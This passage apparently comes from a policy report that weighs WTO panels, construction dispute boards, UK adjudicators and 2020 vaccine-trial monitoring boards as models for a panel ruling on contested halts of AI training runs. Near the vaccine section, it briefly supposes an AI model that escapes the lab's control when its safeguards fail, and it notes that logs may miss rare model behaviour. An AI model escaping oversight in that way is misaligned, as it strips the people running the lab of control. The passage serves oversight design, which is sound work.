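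The panel nevertheless asked both men whether the EC's own assessment showed a danger to people who ate the meat. Boisseau answered partly by comparing the EC's evidence with JECFA's intake limits. At the meeting, the United States asked whether there was enough evidence to assess the five provisionally banned hormones. Boobis replied that JECFA had thought so when he served on it. The Appellate Body thought people in their position would naturally compare the two assessments and favour the one they had helped to write, and would be less likely to ask whether the EC's evidence could support its conclusions.

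The panel had defended its choice by arguing that scientists routinely review criticism of their own field and change their minds when the evidence changes. The Appellate Body agreed that scientists do this, but these two experts had been asked to judge an assessment that explicitly rejected their own. The panel and Canada also argued that JECFA reaches its conclusions by consensus, so they can't be attributed to any one member. The Appellate Body replied that people who join a consensus tend to identify with it, and that a chairman and a rapporteur probably helped shape it.

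Canada's practical objection, that excluding the two men would greatly shrink the pool of experts, is harder to answer. The panel had also called them the best choices among "the very few individuals available" with expertise in assessing risks. The Appellate Body said that it did not want to make selection harder, but that practical difficulty could not outweigh the parties' right to a fair process.

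The Appellate Body had no objection to experts with strong views. But the people who know a body of evidence best have often given an official opinion on it already, and a party that disputes the opinion can then challenge them. The people who wrote the earlier assessment could instead explain it, while other experts judge the criticism. The Appellate Body objected partly to how widely the panel had questioned the two scientists, so it might have accepted this division of roles, though it did not rule on one. The panel had also put questions to JECFA as an organisation, but it thought the two scientists would be freer to comment than JECFA's officials.

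A standing panel for AI halts could face this problem more often than an ad hoc one. Suppose its members had approved the lab's safety tests before a run, and a state then halted the run because it considered those tests inadequate. The members would know the tests well, but they would be judging criticism of their own decision. The joint lab could avoid this by keeping the panel out of routine approvals, but the members would then lose some of the familiarity that makes a standing panel fast.

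The Appellate Body noted that its finding on the experts could by itself have invalidated the panel's conclusions on the ban, and it reversed those conclusions for other reasons as well. It did not decide whether the new ban was lawful, and said the parties had to take that question to a further WTO procedure. Almost three years after the panel began looking for experts, the EC still had its ban and the other two parties could still retaliate.

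### Deadlines and actual times

WTO panels are slow even on paper. The table gives the main time limits in the WTO's rules.

| Stage | Ordinary case | Urgent case |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations before a state can request a panel | 60 days | 20 days |
| Choosing panelists when the parties cannot agree | about 30 days | about 30 days |
| Panel's work, up to its final report to the parties | 6 months | 3 months |
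| From setting up the panel to publishing its report | at most 9 months | at most 9 months |
| Appeal | 60 days, at most 90 | as fast as possible, at most 90 |

The rules on choosing panelists sensibly prevent a state from delaying the process by more than about a month. The WTO's secretariat proposes names, with the help of a roster of qualified people, and the parties may oppose them only for compelling reasons. If the parties have not agreed on the panelists within 20 days of the panel's creation, either one can ask the WTO's director-general to appoint them. The director-general then has ten days to do so.

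Even in urgent cases, which include disputes over perishable goods, the procedure can take about five months to produce a report, and few such goods would last that long. Consultations take 20 days, convening a meeting to set up the panel can take 15, choosing the panelists can take another 30, and the panel's work can take three months. At the 7.2 million dollars a day in the earlier example, five months of idle time would cost about 1.1 billion dollars.

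These limits also leave little room for scientific advice. The model timetable for panels allows 20 to 31 weeks for submissions, meetings, drafting and comments up to the final report, with no separate stage for consulting experts. The next table compares dated stages from three disputes. The hormones figures come from the 2008 appeal ruling, and the tobacco dates come from the WTO's index.

| Dispute | Stage | Time taken |
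|---|---|---|
| Hormones | Adopting the expert procedure to naming six experts, 2005–2006 | 119 days |
| Hormones | Naming the experts to the panel's report, 2006–2008 | 738 days |
| Hormones | Panel's report to the appeal ruling, 2008 | 199 days |
| Tobacco packaging | Request for data to full delivery, 2014 | 32 days |
| Avocados | Request for consultations to the panel's report, 2017–2022 | about 5 years |

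Choosing the experts for the hormones case took 17 weeks, nearly two-thirds of the six months the rules allow for a panel's entire work. A roster of scientists with CVs and disclosures already on file could have saved some of that time. It would not have settled the argument over JECFA, because an expert's work for JECFA became a conflict of interest only when a party attacked JECFA's assessments.

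But choosing the experts took only 119 days, about a seventh of the 28 months between the adoption of the procedure and the panel's report. Those 28 months were more than three times the limit for a whole panel procedure. The remaining two years included the experts' answers, their meeting with the parties, legal argument and drafting. A standing group of scientists could have removed most of the 119 days and perhaps shortened the questioning, but it would have done little to shorten the other stages.

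The appeal must also have exceeded the 90-day maximum, because the Appellate Body issued its report 98 days after making a procedural ruling in the case on 10 July 2008. It was late even though the Appellate Body was a standing tribunal whose members had to be available at short notice, and it dealt only with questions of law. A standing tribunal may still be slow if its members must write long and careful decisions.

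Mexico requested consultations over Costa Rica's avocado restrictions in March 2017, and the panel reported in 2022. The WTO's time limits for an ordinary case add up to about a year, including time for the meeting that sets up the panel. The experts can account for only part of the delay, because the five years also include the consultations and the formation of the panel. The pandemic also fell in this period, and travel restrictions forced at least one other WTO panel to postpone its first meeting with the parties.

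WTO panels do not make interim rulings of the kind a disputed halt would need. Their "interim report" is a draft of the final report for the parties to comment on. The disputed ban normally stays in force throughout. WTO members can tolerate this because most of their trade continues during a dispute, whereas a joint lab might have its main project at a standstill.

### When a state withholds evidence

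In the tobacco case, Ukraine and the Dominican Republic were among the states challenging Australia's law on plain cigarette packaging. On 10 November 2014, Australia asked the panel to obtain information behind a report that the Dominican Republic had submitted. The Dominican Republic supplied part of it, but needed a formal request from the panel to get the rest from private bodies. The panel made the request on 20 November, and the information arrived on 12 December. Ukraine supplied its data on 13 November, but some of the related computer code came more than three weeks later. Although both states were willing to help, getting everything took about a month.

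States have a duty to answer a panel's requests "promptly and fully". Article 13 uses only the word "should", but the Appellate Body ruled in a dispute over Canadian aircraft that this creates an obligation. A panel cannot seize documents or fine anyone. If a state refuses a request, the panel can draw an inference against it, as the Appellate Body confirmed in a case about wheat gluten.

A panel may use experts to understand the parties' evidence but not to make one party's case. The Appellate Body set this limit in a dispute over Japan's farm import rules, where a panel had used its experts' advice to find a breach on a basis that the complaining state, the United States, had not argued. The Appellate Body also faulted a panel in a dispute over American aircraft subsidies for failing to seek information that the EC needed to prove its case.

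Adverse inferences let a panel that is short of time set a deadline and rule without the missing evidence. They work well when a state is hiding something embarrassing. But if a halting state withheld an intelligence report to protect its source, an inference against it could restart a dangerous run. If the state hosting the lab withheld logs, an inference against it would keep the halt in force, which is safer, but would not reveal what the model did.

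Confidentiality can keep evidence out of a ruling even when its holder is willing to share it. WTO panels cannot disclose confidential information without permission. In a copyright dispute, an American organisation gave arbitrators some figures on condition that its lawyers could check any public document before release. The arbitrators concluded that this condition might cover their own award and decided not to use the figures, partly because accepting such terms could make it harder to get evidence in later cases. An AI lab might ask for similar control over anything a panel published about its model.

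### A standing tribunal without members

Appointments to the Appellate Body need the agreement of every WTO member present. The body should have seven people serving four-year terms, three of whom hear each case. The United States has blocked new appointments, complaining among other things that the body ignored its deadlines and reviewed panels' findings of fact. Appointments were still on the agenda in June 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), which dates the problem from 11 December 2019.

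States can still appeal to this empty tribunal. Miranda and Sánchez Miranda (2023) explain in *Chronicle of a Crisis Foretold* that such an appeal leaves a panel's report in "legal limbo", because the WTO cannot adopt recommendations until the appeal is over. The losing state can therefore block a panel's ruling by appealing. Two states can agree in advance to use arbitration instead and accept the result, but a state that expects to lose has little reason to agree.

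Ad hoc panels have fared better because the WTO makes it hard to block them. Once a state insists on a panel, the members can stop it only if all of them agree, including the state that complained. The same rule applies to adopting a report that nobody appeals. But a single objection is enough to block an appointment to the standing tribunal. *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, a news item on the website of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, covers a meeting where Colombia, speaking for 130 members, introduced a proposal for the 95th time to fill the tribunal's vacancies.

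A joint lab's standing panel could collapse in the same way, since it would be available on the first day of a dispute only if states had kept its seats filled. Members could prevent this by letting panelists stay until their successors arrive, or by letting an outside official fill vacancies. They would also need to decide what happens to a halt if the panel cannot rule. If the halt continued, a state that expected to call a halt would gain from leaving the panel empty.

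A final WTO ruling does not end a ban by itself. The losing state may get a "reasonable period" to comply, and if an arbitrator sets that period, the guideline is a maximum of 15 months. If the state does not comply, the usual remedy is compensation or permission to retaliate by suspending trade concessions. The EC lost in 1998 and kept its ban, and the United States and Canada retaliated. Retaliation puts pressure on a government, but it would be a slow way to get chips switched back on.

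### The Permanent Group of Experts

The WTO's agreement on subsidies provides for a Permanent Group of Experts, made up of five independent specialists in subsidies and trade elected by a committee of the member states. A panel may ask the group whether a measure is a prohibited subsidy, such as a payment that depends on exports, and set a deadline for the answer. The panel must accept the group's conclusion unchanged, which gives the group an unusual power that the scientists in the hormones case did not have.

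WTO members have held elections for the group since 1996, but no one had consulted it by 2009, according to *Permanent Group of Experts under the SCM Agreement*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*. The article is too old to show whether a panel has asked for the group's help since then, or whether its seats are filled today.

The group may have gone unused largely because its answer is binding. A dispute over prohibited subsidies can be almost entirely about whether the measure is a prohibited subsidy. In such a case, a panel that asked the group would have to sign a decision that others had made. The Appellate Body has, in other fields, discouraged panels from leaving legal conclusions to experts. In a dispute over Australia's apple imports, it held that scientists could help to assess a risk, but could not decide whether an alternative measure met the level of protection Australia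 had chosen.

Panelists also need less help with subsidies than with hormones, since many have spent their careers on trade law and may feel able to recognise a prohibited subsidy themselves. Asking the group is optional, so each panel can let a later one find out how well the group works. These explanations are inferences from the rules, but they fit the similar neglect of expert review groups, which, like the permanent group, are optional and give a panel less control than questioning individual experts.

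TEAP has had steady work because states must send it their exemption requests before the other parties decide on them. A standing panel for disputed halts would need a similar arrangement, in which every contested halt went to it automatically or at the request of any member. If the joint lab's managers or some other body could choose whether to consult the panel, they might keep the decision for themselves.

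## Construction dispute boards: the same task done by standing and ad hoc panels

Large building projects produce arguments about who should pay for delays, design changes and bad ground. A dispute board usually has one or three independent members, mostly engineers and construction lawyers, who deal with these arguments while the work is still going on. Some projects appoint a standing board at the start and keep it until the end, while others appoint an ad hoc board once a dispute arises. Construction is unusual in having used both kinds of panel for the same task.

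*The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards* (Glover, 2025) traces dispute boards to a road tunnel in Colorado. Claims over the tunnel's first bore had cost the state's highway department about $50 million. The contract for the second bore, put out to bid in 1975, provided for a board of two engineers and a lawyer. The board had nothing to do for more than two years, and the project produced only four small claims, the largest for $550,000. The department and its contractor were also anxious to avoid a repeat of the first bore's troubles, so the board may not have been the only reason for the low number of claims.

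A stalled building site costs money in much the same way as an idle training run. The contractor still pays for crews and cranes, and the owner pays interest on a road or power station that earns nothing. But most disputes don't stop the work. In the *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey* (Nazzini and Macedo Moreira, 2024), 84% of 123 individuals listed extensions of time among the most common claims. Crews can usually keep working while the board decides whether the contractor gets more time, whereas at a joint lab the stoppage itself would be in dispute.

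### FIDIC's change of mind

Many international projects use standard contracts published by FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers. The Red Book is for works that the owner designs, and the Yellow Book is for plant and buildings that the contractor designs. Under the Silver Book, the contractor takes on almost everything and hands over a working facility.

FIDIC's 1999 Red Book provided for a standing board, while its Yellow and Silver Books provided for ad hoc ones, as Aceris Law explains. An ad hoc board normally disbanded once it had ruled. FIDIC had cut back the board's role in the Yellow and Silver Books shortly before publication. In its guidance notes, it still suggested a standing board for projects with a lot of work on site, so it may have thought regular visits were poor value when much of the work was design and manufacturing elsewhere.

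In 2017 FIDIC made standing boards the default in all three books. Reed Smith's *To DAAB or not to DAAB* (2019) links the change to a greater emphasis on avoiding disputes, which is also reflected in the board's new name, the Dispute Avoidance/Adjudication Board. An ad hoc board can do little to avoid a dispute because it is formed only after the dispute arises.

A standing board also spares the parties from agreeing on members when they are already quarrelling. One respondent to the King's College survey described a party that avoided naming a member and went straight to arbitration. Another listed difficulty agreeing on a board among the causes of delay. FIDIC's contracts let an outside official make the appointment if the parties cannot agree, but one respondent had seen an owner reject the person chosen by FIDIC's president. These are individual comments, so they don't show how often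 appointments fail.

A clause calling for a standing board doesn't guarantee that one exists, either. Owners and contractors often deleted the board from the 1999 contracts because of its perceived cost, according to ICE Bookshop's *Using FIDIC this is why you should move to FIDIC 2017*. Glover cites a 2024 study of 454 projects in 74 countries, in which parties deleted or amended the board clause more often than any other. One survey respondent guessed from experience that only about 40% of contracts that called for a board got one. Joint lab members might also be tempted to put off appointing a board while relations were good.

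### Retainers, visits and the 84-day limit

A standing board's members usually receive a monthly retainer for staying available and keeping up with the project. Among 91 individuals who answered Nazzini and Macedo Moreira's survey, 51% put the usual retainer for a board at less than $25,000 a year, and 43% put it between $25,000 and $50,000. AI experts would probably cost more, but $50,000 equals the cost of only ten minutes of idle time at the $7.2 million a day assumed earlier.

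Between disputes, members read progress reports and visit the site. The survey's respondents most often described contracts requiring a visit or meeting every one to four months. Of 118 individuals, 58% said the visits took place as the contract required, while 26% said there were often fewer. Visits give a standing board evidence that an ad hoc panel may never see, because builders cover up foundations and witnesses forget. One respondent complained that parties sometimes wait years before bringing a dispute, by which time the board can no longer inspect the problem. An AI lab can preserve its checkpoints and logs, so reviewers who arrive late would lose less evidence.

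FIDIC gives a board 84 days to decide after it receives a dispute, unless the parties agree to a different period. In 1999 the limit was the same for standing and ad hoc boards, but an ad hoc board first had to be set up. The Yellow and Silver Books allowed the parties 28 days to do this after one of them announced that it would refer a dispute. Under these limits, a standing board cut the wait by a quarter, from 112 days to 84. The saving could be larger if the parties disagreed about who should sit on the board.

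In practice, boards seem to use most of the time they have. When asked how long the process typically took, 41% of 128 individuals and a third of the 24 companies that answered chose 76 to 90 days, a range that includes the 84-day limit. DAC Beachcroft notes that under the 2017 Red and Yellow Books, a claim goes first to the engineer, who administers the contract for the owner and has up to 84 days to rule on it. The board's limit does not include this time. If a lab's management and then its panel each took 84 days to rule on a halt, the idle chips would cost 1.2 billion dollars.

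A standing board can also help informally, sometimes much sooner. According to Mondaq, the parties to a 2017 contract may jointly ask the board for assistance with any issue, and the board may invite them to do so. Either party can prevent this by refusing to join the request. At a joint lab, the same rule would let a halting state keep the panel out until the formal dispute began.

### Comply now, challenge later

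The parties to a FIDIC dispute must promptly follow the board's decision. If neither objects within 28 days, the decision becomes final. If one does object, both must still follow the decision unless and until an arbitration tribunal overturns it, so the loser gains less by dragging out the challenge.

Losing parties have not always complied with decisions. According to Fenwick Elliott's *The 2017 FIDIC dispute resolution procedure*, decisions that were binding but not yet final caused persistent disputes under the 1999 contracts, with severe consequences for some contractors. But FIDIC kept the duty to comply in 2017. Nazzini describes enforcement as "quite burdensome", because without special legislation the winner must start an arbitration or sue for breach of contract. Only 9% of the 128 individuals in the survey had taken part in enforcing a decision, too few to tell how often enforcement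 works.

Governments may find provisional rulings especially hard to accept. One company in the survey said that officials will challenge any decision against them because they have no authority to spend public money on a ruling that isn't final. Glover describes a 2020 Indonesian study in which project owners cited trouble with national auditors as one reason for avoiding boards. Officials in a joint lab might also rather lose a final ruling than accept a provisional one and have to defend doing so at home. States could reduce the problem by authorising their representatives in advance to comply with provisional rulings.

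The evidence is mixed on whether a ruling has to be binding. In the King's College survey, 70% of individuals said that parties complied with binding decisions always or most of the time, against 66% for recommendations. Figures from California's transport department, whose boards made recommendations on 1,182 issues, are less encouraging. The department accepted 57% of the recommendations that went against it, and contractors accepted only 44% of those that went against them. So a purely advisory panel on halts might be least useful in the disputes where states care most about the result.

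The "comply now" rule suits construction because most rulings are about money, which the winner can pay back with interest if an arbitrator later disagrees. Wrongly keeping a halt in force also costs a lab mainly money, but wrongly restarting the run may cause harm before anyone can hear a challenge. Members could reasonably require immediate compliance with an order to stay halted, but allow a few days for appeal before an order to restart takes effect.

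### What the survey can and cannot compare

Nazzini and Macedo Moreira received answers from 156 individuals, 34 companies and similar bodies, 18 institutions that help to appoint boards, and five funders. Together they reported 4,019 boards for 2018 to 2023, of which the funders alone reported about 1,890. The total may count some boards more than once, because several respondents may have reported the same board.

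The survey doesn't separate outcomes for standing and ad hoc boards. The closest available comparison is between individuals, who mostly reported standing boards, and companies, which mostly reported ad hoc ones.

| Answer | Individuals | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Standing boards, as a share of boards reported | 69% of 1,692 | 41% of 217 |
| Satisfied or very satisfied with how long the process took | 80% of 133 | 56% of 25 |
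| Found boards "extremely useful" for avoiding disputes | 50% of 134 | 27% of 26 |
| Suspected the chair of bias no more than 10% of the time | 83% of 125 | 48% of 25 |
| Decisions went to court or arbitration no more than 10% of the time | 67% of 121 | 72% of 25 |
| Later ruling was never substantially different | 44% of 108 | 50% of 22 |

The group that used standing boards more was happier, but this is weak support for standing boards. In that group of individuals, 65% had served on a dispute board, so many of them were rating work they do for a living, while the companies were rating it as customers. The companies reported slightly better results on later challenges and reversals, where personal satisfaction should matter less, but so few companies responded that a six-point gap means very little.

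At least 61% of the 137 individuals who answered a long questionnaire about dispute boards preferred standing boards. The published total is 83%, but it seems to include a group of 22% who were also counted as people whose preference depended on the case. People who like dispute boards were probably more likely to answer the questionnaire.

When companies suspected bias, respondents most often blamed a board member's relationship with the other side. One individual wrote that owners like to appoint their own retired staff, and one company wrote that contractors accept such people for commercial reasons. Formal challenges were still rare. The institutions reported four in six years and upheld none.

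An older survey by the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation (DRBF), a non-profit group that promotes the boards, counted decisions instead of asking for impressions. Glover reports that it covered 231 projects and 512 decisions. The parties complied immediately with 66% of the decisions and took 32 decisions to arbitration, where arbitrators overturned seven. That is 1.4% of all decisions but 22% of those arbitrated. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often boards are wrong, because parties may have left some bad decisions unchallenged when arbitration cost too much, or challenged only the weakest ones. Glover, president of the DRBF's executive board, acknowledges that some readers may doubt its objectivity.

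In 2002, Florida's transport department compared projects with and without dispute boards. Projects with boards finished 11.5 days late on average and ran 12% over budget, while those without finished 105.3 days late and ran 18% over. But the dollar figures imply that projects with boards were roughly 70% larger, and larger projects may have had more experienced managers. The study also compared having a board with having none, so it doesn't show whether an ad hoc board would have done as well.

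About half of the individuals and about half of the companies said that a board usually cost no more than 0.5% of the project's value, while DRBF's *Dispute Board FAQs* gives a range of 0.05% to 0.25%. Even so, six of the seven companies that explained why they had decided against a board mentioned its cost. A retainer is owed even if no dispute arises, so people who expect a project to go well may not want to pay it.

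### Britain's 28-day adjudicators

British construction law provides for quick decisions without a standing board. Under a 1996 act of Parliament, either party to most construction contracts can take a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The adjudicator should receive the case within seven days of the first notice and must decide it within 28 days of receiving it. The party that brought the dispute can allow another 14 days, but both parties must agree to any longer extension.

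That makes about 35 days from notice to decision, seven weeks less than a FIDIC standing board gets for the decision alone. The two processes are not quite equivalent, since an adjudicator usually sits alone and many of the cases are modest. Kennedys' *The future of construction adjudication* puts the most common claim between £125,001 and £500,000. Even so, a short deadline can evidently make an ad hoc reviewer faster than a standing panel.

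The system depends partly on nominating bodies, mostly professional associations that keep rosters of adjudicators. If the parties cannot agree on an adjudicator, one of them asks a nominating body to choose, and the default rules give it five days to do so. The other party cannot block the choice by withholding consent.

A specialist court then backs up the deadline by enforcing the decision within weeks, unless the adjudicator lacked the power to decide the case or treated a party unfairly. In a 2021 judgment that appears in King's College London's *2022 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (2022), Lord Justice Coulson wrote that he knew of no other compulsory system like it. The decision is provisional, and the loser can have the whole dispute heard again in court or arbitration. Few seem to do so. *Trends in Dispute Boards and Adjudication* (King, Macedo Moreira and Glover,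 2025) reports high levels of compliance.

Adjudicators also get plenty of practice. Parties referred a record 2,264 disputes between May 2023 and April 2024, according to Construction Briefing's *Law* (2025). A joint lab might have one contested halt in several years. Its roster could copy the five-day appointment, but its members would need rehearsals to stay ready.

Critics call the process rough justice, and the courts have largely agreed. In a 2000 case, an adjudicator's mistake required the contractor Bouygues to pay a subcontractor that would otherwise have owed it money. The Court of Appeal held that the decision was still binding, but suspended payment because the subcontractor was insolvent. In 2005 the same court accepted that the system puts speed ahead of accuracy.

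Lawyers also complain of ambushes, in which a claimant prepares for months and then serves thousands of pages just before a holiday, leaving the other side a week or two to respond. A halting state could similarly assemble its evidence before calling the halt. Starting with an interim ruling would limit the damage, provided the other states got more time before the full ruling.

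## Vaccine trials halted in 2020: monitoring boards with access to the data

Many large medical trials have a data and safety monitoring board, a standing panel of outside experts, mostly doctors and statisticians. Its members join before anyone is treated and follow the results from the beginning, whereas a construction adjudicator may not see the evidence until a dispute arises. If a participant falls seriously ill, the board advises on whether the trial should continue.

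In autumn 2020, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson (J&J) each halted their Covid-19 vaccine trials after a participant fell ill. The companies decided to stop on their own, so these halts weren't contested in the full sense. But both companies needed others to agree before they could restart, and regulators gave AstraZeneca their agreement weeks apart, although they were reviewing the same illness.

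### What the board can see

In a typical vaccine trial, some volunteers get the vaccine and the rest get a placebo or an unrelated vaccine. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers know who got which. This "blinding" stops expectations from influencing the results, but it also prevents the people running the trial from seeing whether illness is more common among the vaccinated. The monitoring board can check because it has access to the unblinded data. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it is often the only group with that access during the trial.

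A written charter usually sets out the board's membership and meetings, the data it gets and the grounds on which it might recommend stopping the trial. The board discusses unblinded results in closed sessions without the sponsor, the company or university responsible for the trial. According to Hogan Lovells, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises boards to keep separate minutes of open and closed sessions, and can ask for copies when the trial is over.

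The board's main job is to recommend that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial (King & Spalding, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, 2024). So everyone knows before anything goes wrong who the reviewers are, what data they may see and what question they must answer. The WTO's hormones panel, by contrast, took 119 days to choose its experts.

### From an illness to a restart

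The sponsor normally makes the first decision about whether to pause a trial. Johnson & Johnson (2020) said all its trials had guidelines, written in advance, for pausing after an unexpected serious illness that might be related to the treatment. The company distinguished this "study pause" from a "regulatory hold", which a government authority imposes. It typically doesn't announce study pauses but does disclose regulatory holds on its most important trials.

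In Britain, the manufacturer must also report any suspected unexpected serious reaction to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) heard. The board examines the patient's illness, and it can find out whether the patient had the vaccine and look for similar illnesses among the other volunteers.

If the board recommends a restart, the sponsor still has to decide whether to go ahead. Regulators and the ethics committees that oversee the participating hospitals and clinics may also have to agree. A company that can stop a trial on its own may therefore need several approvals to restart it. A joint lab that lets any member call a halt would have the same imbalance, and each additional approval could delay the restart.

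### AstraZeneca: six days in Britain, 47 in the United States

Scientists at the University of Oxford developed AstraZeneca's vaccine, and the university sponsored the trials in Britain and several other countries. AstraZeneca ran the American trial, which began at the end of August. On 6 September Oxford and AstraZeneca paused vaccination in all the trials because a British volunteer had developed symptoms of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord.

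A British review committee completed its investigation within days and told the MHRA that the trial could safely resume. The MHRA agreed, and AstraZeneca announced the restart on 12 September in a statement reproduced in *COVID-19 Vaccine AZD1222 Clinical Trials Resumed in the UK* (2020). Trials in Brazil, India and South Africa resumed soon after. The table includes J&J's trial for comparison.

| Trial | Paused | Restart announced | Days |
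|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca, Britain | 6 September | 12 September | 6 |
| AstraZeneca, Japan | 6 September | 2 October | 26 |
| AstraZeneca, United States | 6 September | 23 October | 47 |
| J&J, United States | 12 October | 23 October | 11 |

The American review began badly. AstraZeneca officials did not mention the pause when they spoke to the FDA by telephone on 8 September, and senior FDA officials learned of it from the news a few hours later, according to The New York Times' *AstraZeneca Missteps Undermined U.S. Faith in Coronavirus Vaccine* (2020). The agency lost only two days, but the episode probably made it less willing to take the company's word.

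The FDA also received the data after other regulators. *Under fire, AstraZeneca CEO defends transparency of COVID-19 vaccine trials* (Kahn, 2020) quotes AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, as saying that Oxford had first concentrated on giving data to the MHRA and to regulators in other countries where it was the sponsor. AstraZeneca then passed the data to the FDA. The Financial Express reported that, according to two people familiar with the inquiry, the data were not in the format the FDA requires. Former US officials complained to Bloomberg Businessweek about how long AstraZeneca took to supply what they asked for. The company maintained that it had shared its data in a timely manner.

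By the start of October, the FDA had also decided to look beyond the one illness and examine earlier trials of similar vaccines by the same scientists, three sources told Reuters (*FDA widens U.S. safety inquiry into AstraZeneca coronavirus vaccine*, 2020). American officials wanted details of every neurological problem in anyone who had ever received the vaccine, Bloomberg Businessweek reported. One vaccine researcher told Fortune (2020) that the FDA was being overly cautious, but she understood why it had to be more careful than European regulators, given the litigiousness and opposition to vaccines in the United States.

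Most of this account comes from unnamed officials and from a company defending itself, so we can't say how many of the extra 41 days were spent waiting for data and how many examining them. Both seem to have added to the delay. On 24 September, a month before the FDA allowed the trial to restart, Soriot said that the agency was already reviewing the company's data on the British illness.

The FDA reached the same conclusion as the other regulators, according to the University of Oxford's *Global clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccine resume* (2020). Its longer review did lead it to advise AstraZeneca to warn volunteers about weakness and numbness, which might indicate a milder form of the same condition, two vaccine experts told Zimmer, Wu and colleagues (2020). But the American trial was paused for nearly seven weeks, during which it couldn't enrol anyone, and the few people who had already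 had a first dose couldn't get their second on schedule.

Each country could restart its own trial, so British volunteers didn't have to wait for the FDA. But a joint lab's training run would probably have to wait for every authority that could block it. At the 7.2 million dollars a day assumed earlier, a six-day halt would cost about 43 million dollars and a 47-day halt about 338 million. If each member state's regulator could veto a restart, the lab might still have to wait for the slowest regulator even if the panel ruled in a week.

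Some of the delay looks avoidable. During the pandemic, the MHRA let companies seeking vaccine approval submit data in packages as they produced it, without waiting for their trials to end. Experts commissioned by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that this had not made the vaccines or trials less safe. The procedure was for approvals, not halts, but a joint lab could similarly send its panel logs and test results throughout a run, in a format agreed in advance. The panel would then need only the evidence from the last few days and anything the halting state had not shared.

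### Johnson & Johnson's 11 days

J&J announced its pause on 12 October. It closed enrolment for the 60,000-person trial while its monitoring board convened, according to Medical Xpress' *Johnson & Johnson pauses Covid vaccine trial as participant becomes ill* (2020). The board and the company's safety doctors then reviewed the participant's illness. On 23 October, J&J said it had consulted the FDA and that the board had recommended resuming recruitment.

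The trial had not yet resumed at the time of this decision. J&J was still seeking approval from ethics committees in the United States and was in talks with regulators elsewhere. Its chief scientific officer, Paul Stoffels, told Zimmer and colleagues that the pause might delay the trial by a week or two, and that nobody at the company knew whether the sick volunteer had received the vaccine. The board could therefore advise on the case without revealing this to J&J's trial team and possibly biasing the rest of the trial.

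The FDA was involved in both American restarts, which the companies announced on the same day, but J&J's case took less than a quarter as long as AstraZeneca's. A generally slow FDA therefore can't alone explain AstraZeneca's delay. J&J was dealing with one illness in a trial that it ran itself. AstraZeneca had two possibly similar neurological cases, both in a British trial with a different sponsor. This compares only two trials, but it suggests that the time to a ruling depends heavily on whether one organisation holds the evidence and how far back the reviewers want to look.

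A joint lab could have AstraZeneca's problem if one state hosted the computers, another ran the safety tests and a third called the halt. Its founding agreement would have to require all three to send evidence directly to the panel. The agreement could also limit the interim ruling to the halted run and leave wider questions, such as whether earlier models had the same fault, for the full ruling.

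### Restarting without knowing the cause

Neither restart required proof that the vaccine was harmless. J&J said it had found "no clear cause" for its volunteer's illness and no evidence that the vaccine was responsible. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the volunteer was a 25-year-old man with blood clotting in his brain. In April 2021, US health agencies recommended a pause in the use of J&J's vaccine after six recipients developed a rare kind of brain clot. The decision to restart may still have been right on the evidence available in October, but that evidence was evidently too thin to settle whether the vaccine had caused the volunteer's illness.

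Some doubt about the AstraZeneca cases also remained in the medical literature. The review *Acute Transverse Myelitis (ATM)* describes three volunteers with the condition in the trials outside the United States. One fell ill 14 days after a second dose, and doctors classified the illness as possibly related to vaccination. This appears to be the September case. Another fell ill ten days after a first dose but turned out to have multiple sclerosis, which matches an earlier, shorter pause in July. The third was in the comparison group and had received only a meningitis vaccine.

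In October 2020, Fortune reported that independent experts thought the vaccine unlikely to have caused either the July or the September illness. An illness can be both "unlikely" to have been caused by a vaccine and "possibly related" to it, so a government could stress whichever phrase supported its preference for continuing or stopping. Reviewers of a disputed halt could leave less room for this by giving a numerical estimate of the danger.

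Even full access to a trial's data may not reveal a rare danger. *Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2* reports on trials in which about 12,000 people received AstraZeneca's vaccine. European regulators later put the reported risk of a rare clotting disorder after this vaccine at about one in 100,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing even one case among 12,000 people is only about one in nine. A panel that reads all of an AI lab's logs could similarly miss something the model does once in a million attempts.

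The boards and regulators dealt with this uncertainty by letting the trials continue under observation, so that doctors could catch further cases. This approach works if early cases are few and the harm stays limited. It would be less suitable for an AI model that might escape the lab's control the first time its safeguards failed, although a panel could still allow a restart with the model cut off from any network.

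### Boards that the sponsor appoints

The sponsor commonly sets up the monitoring board and pays its members, much as AI companies pay some of their outside assessors. A member who hopes to serve on the sponsor's next trial may hesitate to recommend stopping this one. Blinding gives some protection, since a sponsor can't easily argue with the board over results it hasn't seen. A panel ruling on AI halts would lack this protection because the lab's staff would already know what was in the logs.

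The FDA's final guidance on these boards dates from 2006. The agency published a draft update, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), but still listed it as a draft in July 2026. The draft's recommendations are not binding, and under them the sponsor still convenes the board.

AstraZeneca's American trial differed in that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government research agency, appointed its board. In March 2021 the board challenged the company's announcement that its vaccine was 79% effective, a figure based on 141 Covid cases up to 17 February. It wrote to the company that the figures were "potentially misleading" because they were the most favourable ones rather than the most recent. Fortune (2021) reported that the board also took its concerns to the US agency that had helped to pay for the vaccine's development, and part of the NIH made the complaint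 public.

AstraZeneca's team then reviewed 49 more cases in two days, which would normally have taken weeks, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. The revised efficacy figure was 76%, a statistically insignificant change from the interim figure. Executives were upset that nobody had contacted them before the complaint became public. The board had approved the interim analysis a few days earlier, though it had told the company to watch for newer cases that might change the result.

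The board was clearly not under AstraZeneca's control, but a public agency had appointed it and it could complain to government officials. A board chosen and paid by the company might have been more reluctant to speak up. The dispute was also about a press announcement, which the company could correct in two days, rather than about stopping the trial. A joint lab could still have an outside body appoint its panel, and could give the panel the right to report to every member state at once, so that neither the lab's managers nor the halting state could keep its findings secret.

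## Olympic arbitrators: rulings on suspensions within days

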